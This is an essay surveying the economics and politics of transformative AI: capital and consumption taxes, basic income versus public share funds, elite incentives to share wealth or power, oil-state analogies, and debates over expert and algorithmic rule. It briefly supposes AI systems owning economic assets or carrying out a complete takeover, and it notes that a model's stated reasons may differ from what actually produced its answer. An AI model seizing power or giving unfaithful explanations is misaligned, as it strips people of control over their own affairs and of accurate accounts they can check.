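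Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital income. In the earlier example, savers want 3% a year and stop building when the country has nine times its original capital, which leaves total wages 80% higher than at the start. If the government takes 40% of what capital earns after wear and tear, capital has to earn 5% before the tax to leave savers with 3%. Savers then stop building at about three times the original capital, and total wages end up only 29% higher than at the start. The tax raises less than 60% of what workers lose in wages, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

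The result depends on Albrecht's long-run benchmark, in which savers supply any amount of capital at a 3% return and none below it. This is an extreme assumption. If rich people kept saving at a 2% return, less capital would disappear and its owners would bear more of the tax. The loss of wages would also take years to appear, since existing machines would remain after the tax was introduced. A tax on profits that a company earns only because it has no competitors would discourage less investment.

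The objection also matters less as wages shrink. When nearly all income goes to capital, most people have little pay to lose, and Mowshowitz notes that a very small tax on such a rich economy could support everyone. Capital taxes are therefore most dangerous for workers during the transition, when a government might be most tempted to raise taxes in a hurry.

Capital can also leave the country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place and puts all new investment in the other country. If the return is 5% a year, the other country has twice as much capital as the first after about a decade. If the return is 100%, this takes less than a year. Governments could agree on a common rate, but each would gain by undercutting the others, and a tax haven that grew fast enough might become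 too powerful to punish. Land is easier to tax because it can't move abroad. However, a tax can't take more than the land earns, and all natural resources together earn only about 5% of income.

### Taxing what people spend

The economist Tom Holden proposed taxing consumption instead, arguing that what people consume matters more than what they own. In a note added in January, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would not discourage saving, because it takes the same share of spending whenever people spend. But it would let ownership of capital become ever more concentrated, and they want to spread power as well as income. Under a 20% tax on purchases, a nurse who spends her whole income would pay a sixth of it in tax, while an heir who receives $100 million and buys $5 million worth of goods would pay 1%.

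Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect governments to need new taxes as AI reduces the demand for human labour. They suggest taxing AI services that people use for themselves, but not the AI that companies use in production. For example, a household would pay tax on an AI tutor, but a factory would pay none on the AI that runs its machines.

In the longer run, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, and a tax on consumption would then miss much of the economy. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because taking too much now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

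### Cheques or shares

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Basic capital gives everyone a share in companies or machines, usually through a public fund, and pays them whatever that share earns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares these and other policies using a model in which output needs both physical capital and thinking that either people or AI can do.

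They consider several futures. If AI remains a tool, or can do only some essential tasks, people stay necessary and keep a substantial share of income. Inequality may rise for a long time but eventually falls back towards its earlier level. If AI can do every essential task, the share of income going to physical capital, including chips and robots, approaches 100%. The share going to AI software rises at first and then falls towards zero. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every copy needs a chip to run on, so the income goes to the chips' owners.

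In another future, AI systems own part of the economy. Inequality among people might then decline, but only because people as a group would have a smaller share of the economy. Similarly, if foreigners own a poor country's AI, people in that country may become more equal but have less. Growiec and colleagues also describe a complete takeover by AI, in which no human policy would matter.

The table gives their long-run results for an economy where AI can do every essential task and people still own the capital. Every policy except basic capital pays out its revenue as a basic income.

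| Policy | Spreads ownership? | Narrows income gaps? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Yes | Yes | People must not be able to sell their shares |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | No | Yes | Owners can move capital abroad or lobby for smaller payments |
| Permits to build chips and robots | No | Yes | Countries have to agree on a cap and monitor it |
| Tax on land or energy | No | Somewhat | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
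| Tax on consumption | No | Somewhat | AI may absorb resources that no person consumes |
| Tax on the use of AI models | No | No | Software's share of income shrinks towards zero |

The tax on AI use might still work well for a while, perhaps better than a capital tax, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But a government that relied on it permanently would see its revenue shrink. The group behind *AI 2027* proposes that states auction permits to build chips and robots and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, which makes the charge harder to avoid than a tax on profits.

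The model ranks policies by how they affect inequality and gives no quantitative forecasts. It assumes that households keep saving enough to sustain growth, so it can't settle the dispute between Albrecht and the supporters of capital taxes. Growiec and colleagues have good reasons for preferring policies that reach the owners of chips and robots, but they have not measured how much those policies would slow growth.

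By itself, a basic income raises everyone's income by the same amount and does not change the dollar gap between any two people. Its effect on inequality therefore depends largely on who pays for it. The payment also has to grow with the economy. In the worked example with σ at 2, a fixed payment that started at 14% of average income would be worth only 4% of it after the economy had expanded. By contrast, the share of national income going to a public fund that owned a fifth of all capital would rise from 8% to almost 14% without any new law.

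Building such a fund takes time and money. The government has to buy the shares, which may mean taxing people to pay for them, or require companies to hand some over. Imas points out that it also has to choose the right companies, since today's leading AI company could fail and an unknown robotics firm could take its place. Buying shares in many companies reduces this risk, as long as shares in the valuable ones are for sale. A basic income can start much sooner, so he expects governments to need a combination of policies.

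If people could sell their shares, ownership could quickly become concentrated again. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold them cheaply, and others put them into funds that collapsed. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would stop a family from selling its share to pay for an operation or start a business.

Imas prefers people owning shares to receiving government payments because people who can't earn wages and live on a government cheque depend on whoever is in office, which he considers dangerous. Shares would give them the same legal claim as any other investor. A government could still tax the dividends away or change the fund's rules, but it would have to take something that people already owned.

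## Would rulers share wealth with people they no longer need?

The people who control the state could stop paying a basic income or take the money in a public fund. Rulers in the past shared money and power partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and partly because they feared them. With advanced AI, rulers might no longer need or fear them.

### Why elites gave people the vote

In the nineteenth century, Britain's Parliament repeatedly gave the vote to people who could then use it to tax the rich. Total taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite accepted this because it feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told Parliament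 in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

An elite that fears a revolt could pay people not to rebel, but revolts are possible only occasionally, such as after a lost war or a bad harvest, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The drone company's owner faced the same commitment problem. Giving poor people the vote avoids this problem because they can then set taxes themselves every year.

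Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in a share *q* of years, the elite can pay them at most 10 units a year, and a unit that arrives next year is worth 0.9 today. If the elite pays only when it is threatened, its offer in a dangerous year is worth

10 + 90 × *q*

If the poor pose a threat in one year out of ten, the elite's offer is worth 19 units to them. A revolt that left them 5 units a year better off for good would be worth 50, so they would revolt. Democracy would pay them 10 units every year and be worth 100, so the vote would satisfy them. If they pose a threat in six years out of ten, the elite's offer is worth 64, and they would accept it.

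A permanently well-organised working class may get payments instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Germany got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919.

### When repression becomes cheap

The elite can also use force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson include this option and compare what the elite would lose under each. Suppose the elite would lose everything in a revolution, and nobody believes its promises to share money. It would lose 30 units in taxes under democracy and 40 under repression, counting soldiers' pay, lost production and the risk that the army changes sides, as Romania's did in December 1989. The elite therefore chooses democracy. If automation cuts the loss from repression to 10 and nothing else changes, it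 chooses repression.

Handouts would also be at risk if repression became cheap. If payments of 20 units were enough to prevent a revolt, an elite would make them when repression cost 40 units but stop when it cost only 10.

Greater inequality also makes repression more attractive to the elite, because a poor majority has more to gain from taxing a very rich minority. In the model, democracy emerges only at middling levels of inequality, because people in fairly equal societies don't revolt and elites in very unequal ones prefer repression to democracy. If ownership became as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, democracy might cost the elite 60 units instead of 30, and repression would look attractive even if it cost 50.

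Carvalho applies the theory to AI and concludes that elites would have no incentive to pay a basic income. Strikes would be ineffective because machines would do the work, and surveillance would make revolts harder to organise. The conclusion follows if elites care only about their own wealth and safety, as they do in the model.

### Generosity becomes cheap too

Growth, however, would make sharing easier. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, the elite gets 40, and a decent income for everyone else costs 30. Paying for that income would take three-quarters of what the elite gets. If output grew tenfold and the elite's share rose to 95%, the elite would get 950 units, and the same decent income would take about 3% of that.

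A completely selfish elite that could repress people for 10 units would still do so, because it would save 20 units compared with sharing. But those 20 units are only about 2% of its income, so even a slight concern for other people might be enough to make it share. Not everyone in the elite would have to be generous. If a hundred families split the 950 units equally, about a third of them could cover the whole cost of sharing by giving a tenth of their income, as long as the others didn't stop them.

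This assumes that a decent income still costs 30 units. It would cost more if land and energy became scarce, or if people's idea of a decent life rose with the wealth around them.

Economic growth doesn't make sharing power cheaper in the same way. A majority that votes itself 30% of output takes 30 units from an economy of 100 and 300 from an economy of 1,000. A rich elite might therefore be willing to keep everyone comfortable but still refuse to let them vote on how much they get.

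People can also refuse to pay for things they could easily afford. In 2024 the rich countries in the OECD's aid committee gave 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, less than half the 0.7% target the United Nations adopted in 1970. Most recipients cannot vote in the donor countries, and donors hardly depend on their work, so the figure is a rough guide to what people give when they need nothing back. It is about a ninth of the 3% of output in the example. Rulers might well feel closer to their compatriots than taxpayers do to strangers abroad, so they might give more.

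### The Swing riots

Britain offers an unusually good test of whether fear made voters support reform. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began setting fires and attacking threshing machines, which took away much of their winter work. The unrest, known as the Swing riots, spread across the English countryside. Britain held a general election just before the riots peaked and another in the spring of 1831. The second was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote, which the Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

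Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of a constituency's seats that reformers won by about half a percentage point, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Across England, reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. Depending on the method, the riots account for between half and all of this rise.

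Two checks suggest that places with many riots were not simply turning towards reform anyway. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, before most of them happened, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect in 1831. The riots also spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck could use travel time from there to isolate differences in exposure that probably had little to do with local politics.

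The labourers did not get the vote. The 1832 reform raised the electorate from 2–3% to 4–6% of the English population, mostly by admitting men with some property, while the government put down the riots by force. If future rulers did the same, they might share power with engineers or local officials who could help a revolt succeed, and use drones against everyone else.

Even in Britain, politicians had motives besides fear. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831, when the bill passed a stage in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part, and that some members voted for the bill because their counties would gain seats.

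Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico go further in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* (2004), arguing that an elite may extend the vote even when it faces no threat. When few people can vote, politicians compete by offering favours to individual members of the elite. With a larger electorate, they have to offer programmes that benefit many people, much as leaders with a large winning coalition do. If those programmes are valuable enough, most of the elite gains too. A rich merchant, for example, might lose a government contract but benefit more from clean water.

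More recent transitions also have mixed causes. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. So elites might still share power even if nobody could threaten a revolt. But the motive Lizzeri and Persico describe would also weaken if machines could build the rich their own water supply, clinics and roads.

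### Governments that live on oil

Oil states show how governments behave when their money doesn't come from their citizens' work, so Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Hadshar, they expect governments to lose their selfish reason to educate people once AI brings in the money. They add that companies offer good pay because they need staff, and would lose that reason too. Parents might still want human teachers, but no one with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

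Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their revenue for early signs of this. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would worry if other countries' budgets began to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But the revenue share alone is not a reliable sign, since Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world.

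Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) found that among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. This pattern was not limited to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can buy people off with low taxes and generous spending, they can afford more police and soldiers, and their countries can get rich without the education and industrial jobs that help people to organise.

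Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general the countries didn't, and some of the tests suggested a slight benefit to democracy.

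Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and after that, oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. If this is right, much depends on who collects the profits from AI. Companies collect them now. A tax large enough to fund a basic income would protect people from poverty, but it would also give the government an income that depends on a few firms and hardly at all on its citizens.

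When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a watchful press. It put much of the oil money into a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 for each resident. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

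Oman had no such institutions. In 1971, 159 of every thousand children born there died young, and by 2010 only 9 did. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and one autocrat ruled it for most of the same period, but infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *The Intelligence Curse* reports this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to threats of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion, and built schools and clinics partly to win people over.

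Oman's experience therefore supports Acemoglu and Robinson's point that fear makes rulers generous, and shows that a ruler can stay generous for decades without giving people the vote. But Drago and Laine don't expect rulers with advanced AI to follow Oman's example, because such rulers could detect nearly every plot and use drones against any they missed. Even payments won by a revolt could stop later. When its oil income fell, Oman itself cut subsidies and, in 2021, introduced a 5% sales tax.

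The comparison with oil understates the danger of AI in some ways. Oil can pay for soldiers but cannot replace them, so even the sultan needed an army of people. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate their citizens for other work. Saudi Arabia has tried to develop other industries, but a government funded by AI might never need to.

The comparison with oil states is too pessimistic in other ways. Many governments were already weak or authoritarian when they found oil, while the leading American AI companies operate in a country that has held elections for more than two centuries. An oil state also has to pay human doctors and teachers. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a ruler could provide good medical care for very little money. But a ruler might not provide it even if it were cheap. Equatorial Guinea's government could have afforded to save many more of the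 country's children, but it spent the money on a small circle around the president.

### Inequality that feeds on itself

Even without a coup, democracies can also become less willing to share wealth. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a feedback loop in which AI lowers the value of many people's work, which increases inequality. The rich then gain more influence over politicians, corruption grows, and angry voters turn to populists. The weakened democracy does less to tax or regulate the rich, so inequality rises further.

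The size of this effect depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose every extra point of inequality leads to political changes that add another *f* points, which have the same effect in turn. If *f* is below 1, an initial increase of one point eventually grows to 1/(1 − *f*) points, which is 1.25 points when *f* is 0.2 and 10 points when *f* is 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, inequality keeps rising until something else stops it. Nobody has measured *f* for AI, and it may well differ between countries.

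Some evidence suggests that inequality weakens democracy. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) examined the roughly two dozen countries where elected leaders have undermined democracy since about 2000, and found that inequality was among the strongest predictors of where this happened. This is a correlation, and something else may cause both inequality and the erosion of democracy.

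It is less certain that weakening democracy increases inequality in turn. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality after tax. If healthy democracies often redistribute little, weakening them may not increase inequality much. The effect may become stronger when most people have no wages and depend on the state for income.

Feedback also works in reverse, so an early improvement could grow. Bell and Korinek (2024) summarize their argument in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, where they recommend stronger unions, public funding of election campaigns, letting citizens decide part of the public budget, and AI that makes workers more useful. Timing matters most for unions, which lose their main source of leverage, the strike, once employers can run a business without staff.

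### Changing what voters want

An elite that must win elections can try to change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, December 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its policies, can pay to shift public opinion, and doesn't know which policy it will prefer next year. The model is about political division in general, but a basic income is a convenient example.

Suppose 90% of voters support the payment. If the elite later wants to cut it, it has to change the minds of 40% of voters. If support is near 50%, it has to persuade almost nobody. When a single elite steps in, it therefore always moves opinion towards an even split, and cheaper persuasion lets it get there faster. People would keep the vote, but the majority supporting the payment would always be easy to overturn.

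Rival elites can reverse this effect. If two elites alternate in power, each knows that the other will inherit the public opinion it leaves behind, and a rival can easily win over an evenly divided public. The one in power may therefore try to build a majority so large that overturning it would not be worthwhile.

For example, suppose that winning a policy is worth 1 unit to the rival, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². Moving 20% of the public costs 1 unit, so a policy with 70% support is safe, because the rival would gain nothing by cutting that support to 50%. If AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, a safe policy needs 90% support. If AI makes it 16 times cheaper, the rival could profitably overturn even unanimous support, and neither side can protect a policy by building a large majority. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, opinion ends up evenly split when persuasion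 is very cheap, even with two elites. Competition between elites therefore helps only while persuasion remains fairly expensive.

The model is not based on data, and in each period only the elite in power can influence opinion, whereas real oppositions campaign too. People are probably also harder to persuade when their own income is at stake, and Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis of field experiments suggests that ordinary campaigning hardly changes anyone's choice of candidate. AI advisers with personal information about each voter might be more persuasive, but they would have to be far more persuasive to produce the results in the simulations.

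### Votes, kindness and property

One reply to these worries is that most people in rich countries already have the vote and can vote for a share of the wealth. This puts them in a much better position than the labourers of 1830, because an elite that wanted to exclude them would have to break rules that judges, officials and soldiers are used to obeying.

The reply is weaker if the elite can take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich have a reason to mount a coup when democracy redistributes a lot of their wealth. As with repression, an obedient machine army could make a coup easy enough to be worthwhile.

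People can also keep the vote but lose most of its value. After 1870, all German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the parliament couldn't appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy. The elections over handouts that Hadshar describes would be similar.

Carvalho trusts the rulers' consciences less than others do, and doubts that a moral commitment to democracy would survive, because elites would hardly meet anyone outside their own group. Even a feudal lord dealt every day with a steward, a butler and a blacksmith. A family with advanced robots could grow its own food and make its own clothes without employing anyone, and would buy and sell so little that the state would find it hard to tax.

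Carvalho may be too pessimistic about the first generation of rulers. The people most likely to control advanced AI grew up in societies with public schools and elections, and many have relatives who live on a wage. These rulers' grandchildren might not know anyone who does. It would therefore make sense to have rulers commit early to sharing wealth, while they still feel some connection to everyone else.

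Drago and Laine also warn that a state that taxes its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind states that don't. But this handicap shrinks as the economy grows. A country that spends 3% of its output on its people can still invest nearly as much as a rival that spends nothing.

How safe the payments are also depends on their legal form. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor used his veto to cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the money, because the legislature has to approve it each year. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to pay the full amount, but the legislature still approved less.

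An asset that people own themselves is harder to take away. South Korea's 1949 land reform redistributed half of the country's farmland, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its own between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson see both reforms as a response to the threat of a communist revolution. The families who received land kept it, which protected their income, and both countries stayed fairly equal. But neither became a democracy until decades later.

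A farmer also occupies the land and knows how to work it, so a government that wants it back has to send someone to remove him. A share in a robot company is only an entry in a register, and whoever controls the register can delete it. If people's shares were spread across companies in several countries, no single government could cancel all of them.

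## Could rule by AI-aided experts be legitimate?

Suppose a small group controlled every share register in the world but never erased anyone's holdings, governed well, and left everyone richer and safer than people are now. Its subjects could still ask what gave it the right to decide for them. Philosophers have argued about this question since Plato, mostly without considering machines.

### The argument for expert rule

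Plato's *Republic*, from around 375 BC, compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. They dismiss the one man aboard who understands the stars as a useless stargazer. Plato wanted cities to be ruled by guardians, who would study mathematics and philosophy into their thirties, spend fifteen years in lesser offices, and start to rule at 50. They would own no land or gold, because he didn't trust knowledge alone to keep them honest. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) says Plato had partly given up on rule by guardians by the time he wrote the *Laws*. It predicts that technocratic planning will return as technology increases people's confidence in experts.

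The American philosopher David Estlund, who rejects the argument for expert rule, has given it its clearest form. In slightly simplified terms, it runs:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. If some people know better, they should have authority over the rest.
4. Therefore, those who know best should rule.

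In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff calls this kind of regime an epistocracy. Its best-known living defender is the American philosopher Jason Brennan. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he considers limiting the vote to people who pass a test, giving extra votes to those who know more, or creating a council of people who have passed a hard exam and can veto laws but not make them. He doesn't call for philosopher kings. Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant could fairly complain if the jurors had slept through the evidence, and he thinks citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant voters choose their government.

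AI strengthens premise 2, since an official with a very good model could know far more than any minister has. But it weakens part of Brennan's case. Voters know little partly because one vote almost never decides an election, so hours of study aren't worth the trouble. If an honest AI adviser could explain a party's tax plan in two minutes, many more people might find it worth asking.

### Do experts know the better answers?

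One could reject premise 1 by saying that political views are just matters of taste. This would defeat the argument for expert rule, but it would also mean that a government that let children starve had made no mistake. Others reject premise 2 and say that political knowledge is spread evenly. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and focuses on premise 3.

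The political scientist Robert Dahl disputed premise 2 more strongly. In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), he called all such schemes "guardianship" and argued that governing takes moral understanding as well as technical knowledge. Nuclear strategy was one of his examples. A physicist can calculate how many people a bomb would kill, but this doesn't make the physicist a better judge of whether to threaten a city. Guardians would also need the virtue to act on what they knew. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) finds two related arguments in Dahl: that an elite won't do what it knows is right unless the people control it, and that only the people can determine who belongs to that elite.

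Shaveko rejects these arguments because governing takes skills and virtues that some people have more of than others. That is surely true, but a society would still need a way to find those people. Whoever wrote the entrance exam for guardians would already have to know what wisdom in government is, and could easily favour allies.

A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no group of people could have. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this would show whether Dahl's critique depends on human limits or on something more basic about government. At least for AI-aided experts, the half of the critique about virtue would still apply. The model might know every moral argument ever made and predict how each citizen would respond to it, but people would still choose which of its answers to act on.

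Hélène Landemore, a French political theorist at Yale, makes a different argument against premise 2. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a large and varied group can be wiser than its wisest members. Her argument rests partly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If a question has two possible answers and each of 1,001 citizens has an independent 55% chance of picking the right one, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. A committee of eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time will be right only about 92% of the time.

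The theorem also implies that if each citizen has a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because they share a mistake about trade or crime, the majority will almost always be wrong. Landemore therefore puts more weight on discussion among people who think differently, since they notice different problems and can correct one another. Rost observes that Landemore means differences among human minds, and that nobody has shown this advantage would hold against a far more capable kind of mind.

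AI could also remove the independence that the theorem needs. If all 1,001 citizens asked the same assistant and did what it recommended, they would in effect cast one vote. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, each citizen would be right much more often than before, but the majority would be right 90% of the time instead of 99.9%. On questions that most people get wrong, the assistant would help the majority too. Citizens would do best with several assistants that made different mistakes.

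### What makes an expert boss?

Estlund grants that some people know better than others but denies that anything follows from this about who should rule. He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks the expert who is right, "what makes you boss?" The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of a dietitian who knows better than her brother-in-law what he should eat. She may advise him but not padlock his fridge.

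Estlund also proposes that nobody may rule over others without a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Expert rule fails this condition, he argues, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that any group that passes the exam has biases the exam can't detect. For instance, if most of those who passed were rich city-dwellers, they might sincerely misjudge what a bus service is worth to a village, and further study wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake.

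Brennan's clever answer is that a vote is also a small amount of power over other people. He therefore doesn't need to show that knowledge entitles anyone to rule, only that ignorance disqualifies people from ruling others. The question "what makes you boss?" then applies to a voter who has never heard of the candidates. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* calls this argument the highlight of his article on the subject.

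This challenges democrats to defend their view, but it doesn't establish Brennan's case for epistocracy. Once the ignorant have lost their votes, the remaining voters rule over them as well as over one another, and they need to justify that. They also have to decide who counts as ignorant, and reasonable people disagree about that.

Mulligan thinks Estlund's condition would rule out every form of government. Some reasonable people don't accept democracy either, so if any reasonable objection is fatal, democracy is illegitimate too. Estlund replies that majority rule does involve some people ruling others, but doesn't declare anyone's judgement inferior. A citizen who loses a vote has been outnumbered, and may win the next one. This difference may be too small to support so much of the argument, especially for a small minority that loses every time.

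A society may not have to choose between voters and experts. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces rule by more competent people and avoids both of Estlund's objections. No exam board has to decide who is wise, because voters tend to choose representatives they think are abler than themselves. A member of parliament also has more reason to study a law than a citizen has to study a whole manifesto, because the member's vote may decide whether the law passes. A parliament that hired excellent AI-aided advisers would gain much of what epistocrats hope for without taking away anyone's vote.

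### Would good government be enough?

Several philosophers would object to rule by experts even if the experts governed better and everyone could identify them, because these philosophers care about how people stand towards one another as well as about results.

Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, bases his argument on equality that people can see. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's. Even a ruler who sincerely tries to treat all citizens equally will therefore apply the ruler's own understanding of equality. Citizens need a way to confirm that their interests count as much as anyone else's, and Christiano thinks an equal vote on the laws provides it. For example, a miner's widow who has no vote has to take the experts' word that they have weighed her pension fairly.

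In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny bases a similar conclusion on a complaint against inferiority. People can reasonably object to being under another person's power, even if that person treats them well, as a servant can object to having a master. In a democracy the majority can force a citizen to do things, but no individual has more say than that citizen.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill. One of his examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose adoring husband lets her do almost anything she likes but could legally stop her. By the same reasoning, a committee that could end everyone's basic income dominates people even if it would never do so, and they would be free only if they shared control over it.

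Elections are only part of that control. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that the framers of the US Constitution also relied on friction inside government, and did not have to consider what would happen if software removed it.

The best answer to all these philosophers is that results can matter more. If an expert government would save a million children whom a democracy would let die, a parent might not think an equal vote was worth those lives. The American philosopher Richard Arneson defends the general view that nobody has a right to power over others except as a means to good outcomes, and that democracy is justified if it produces them. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* takes the middle position that both outcomes and procedure have to count. A concern only for outcomes could justify torturing witnesses if that made verdicts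 more accurate, and a concern only for procedure could justify a respectful process that reliably led to disaster.

That position seems right, and it gives the experts a heavy burden of proof. They would have to show that their results were much better and that nobody could get similar results in a less objectionable way. An elected government can usually hire the same experts and use the same AI, so the million children would count in favour of expert rule only if voters would have rejected the experts' advice.

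Kolodny's objection might not apply to rule by a machine alone, because people would all be equally powerless and none of them would be another's inferior. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues more generally that the standards philosophers use for human rulers apply somewhat less strongly to algorithmic ones. Neither point helps the case for rule by AI-aided experts, because the experts are people, and everyone else would be their inferior in the way Kolodny has in mind.

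### When nobody can follow the reasons

Danaher worries about "algocracy", a system in which algorithms structure how people take part in public decisions. He distinguishes secrecy about data from opacity, where people couldn't follow the reasons for a decision even if they saw everything. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, in his view, because it leaves less room for both.

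Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is free space. This saves space and time, but the staff can no longer find anything without the software, and nobody could check its choices by walking round. He fears that government will become similar, with people nominally in charge of systems they cannot second-guess.

Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, as well as know roughly what it is for. If a tax office uses a model to pick people to audit, for example, it isn't enough for everyone to know that the model looks for likely tax evaders. He admits that getting rid of such systems would have drawbacks. They catch evaders whom an understaffed office would miss, and a carefully built system might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaced.

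Courts and agencies normally owe people reasons about their own case. An official who refuses a man a disability allowance has to point to a rule and to facts about him. A model might refuse it because most people with a similar record turned out to be able to work, which is a fact about other people. He may be an exception, and if he can't find out which similarities counted against him, he has nothing to dispute.

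Human officials can't always explain their decisions either. A customs officer may search the right suitcase without knowing what made its owner seem suspicious. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, replies that explaining a decision doesn't require knowing what went on in anyone's mind. An institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. It could do the same when it uses an algorithm. Danaher was also writing before today's language models, which can at least put an argument into plain words for citizens to challenge, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

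Lazar, an Australian philosopher, describes power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and beliefs of people who cannot do the same in return. Algorithms concentrate this power. Many American courts use a risk score called COMPAS when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The head of the company behind it could change decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness, something no single judge could do.

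Lazar argues that such power must pass three tests: what it is for, how people use it, and who they are. Good aims satisfy only the "what" test. The "how" test requires limits, known rules, equal treatment of like cases, and a way to challenge decisions and replace those responsible. The "who" test requires authorisation by the people subject to the power. A reasonably competent citizen must also be able to find out whether the power passes these tests. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer pick a hundred litter constables in secret, with no record of the choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper, the passer-by cannot tell the constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

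Even when the right people hold power, they can exercise it illegitimately. In March 2025 the US State Department, which answers to an elected president, began using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Within a month and a half, the press had counted 1,400 cancelled visas. The department showed the students no evidence and didn't explain what part the AI had played, according to Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*.

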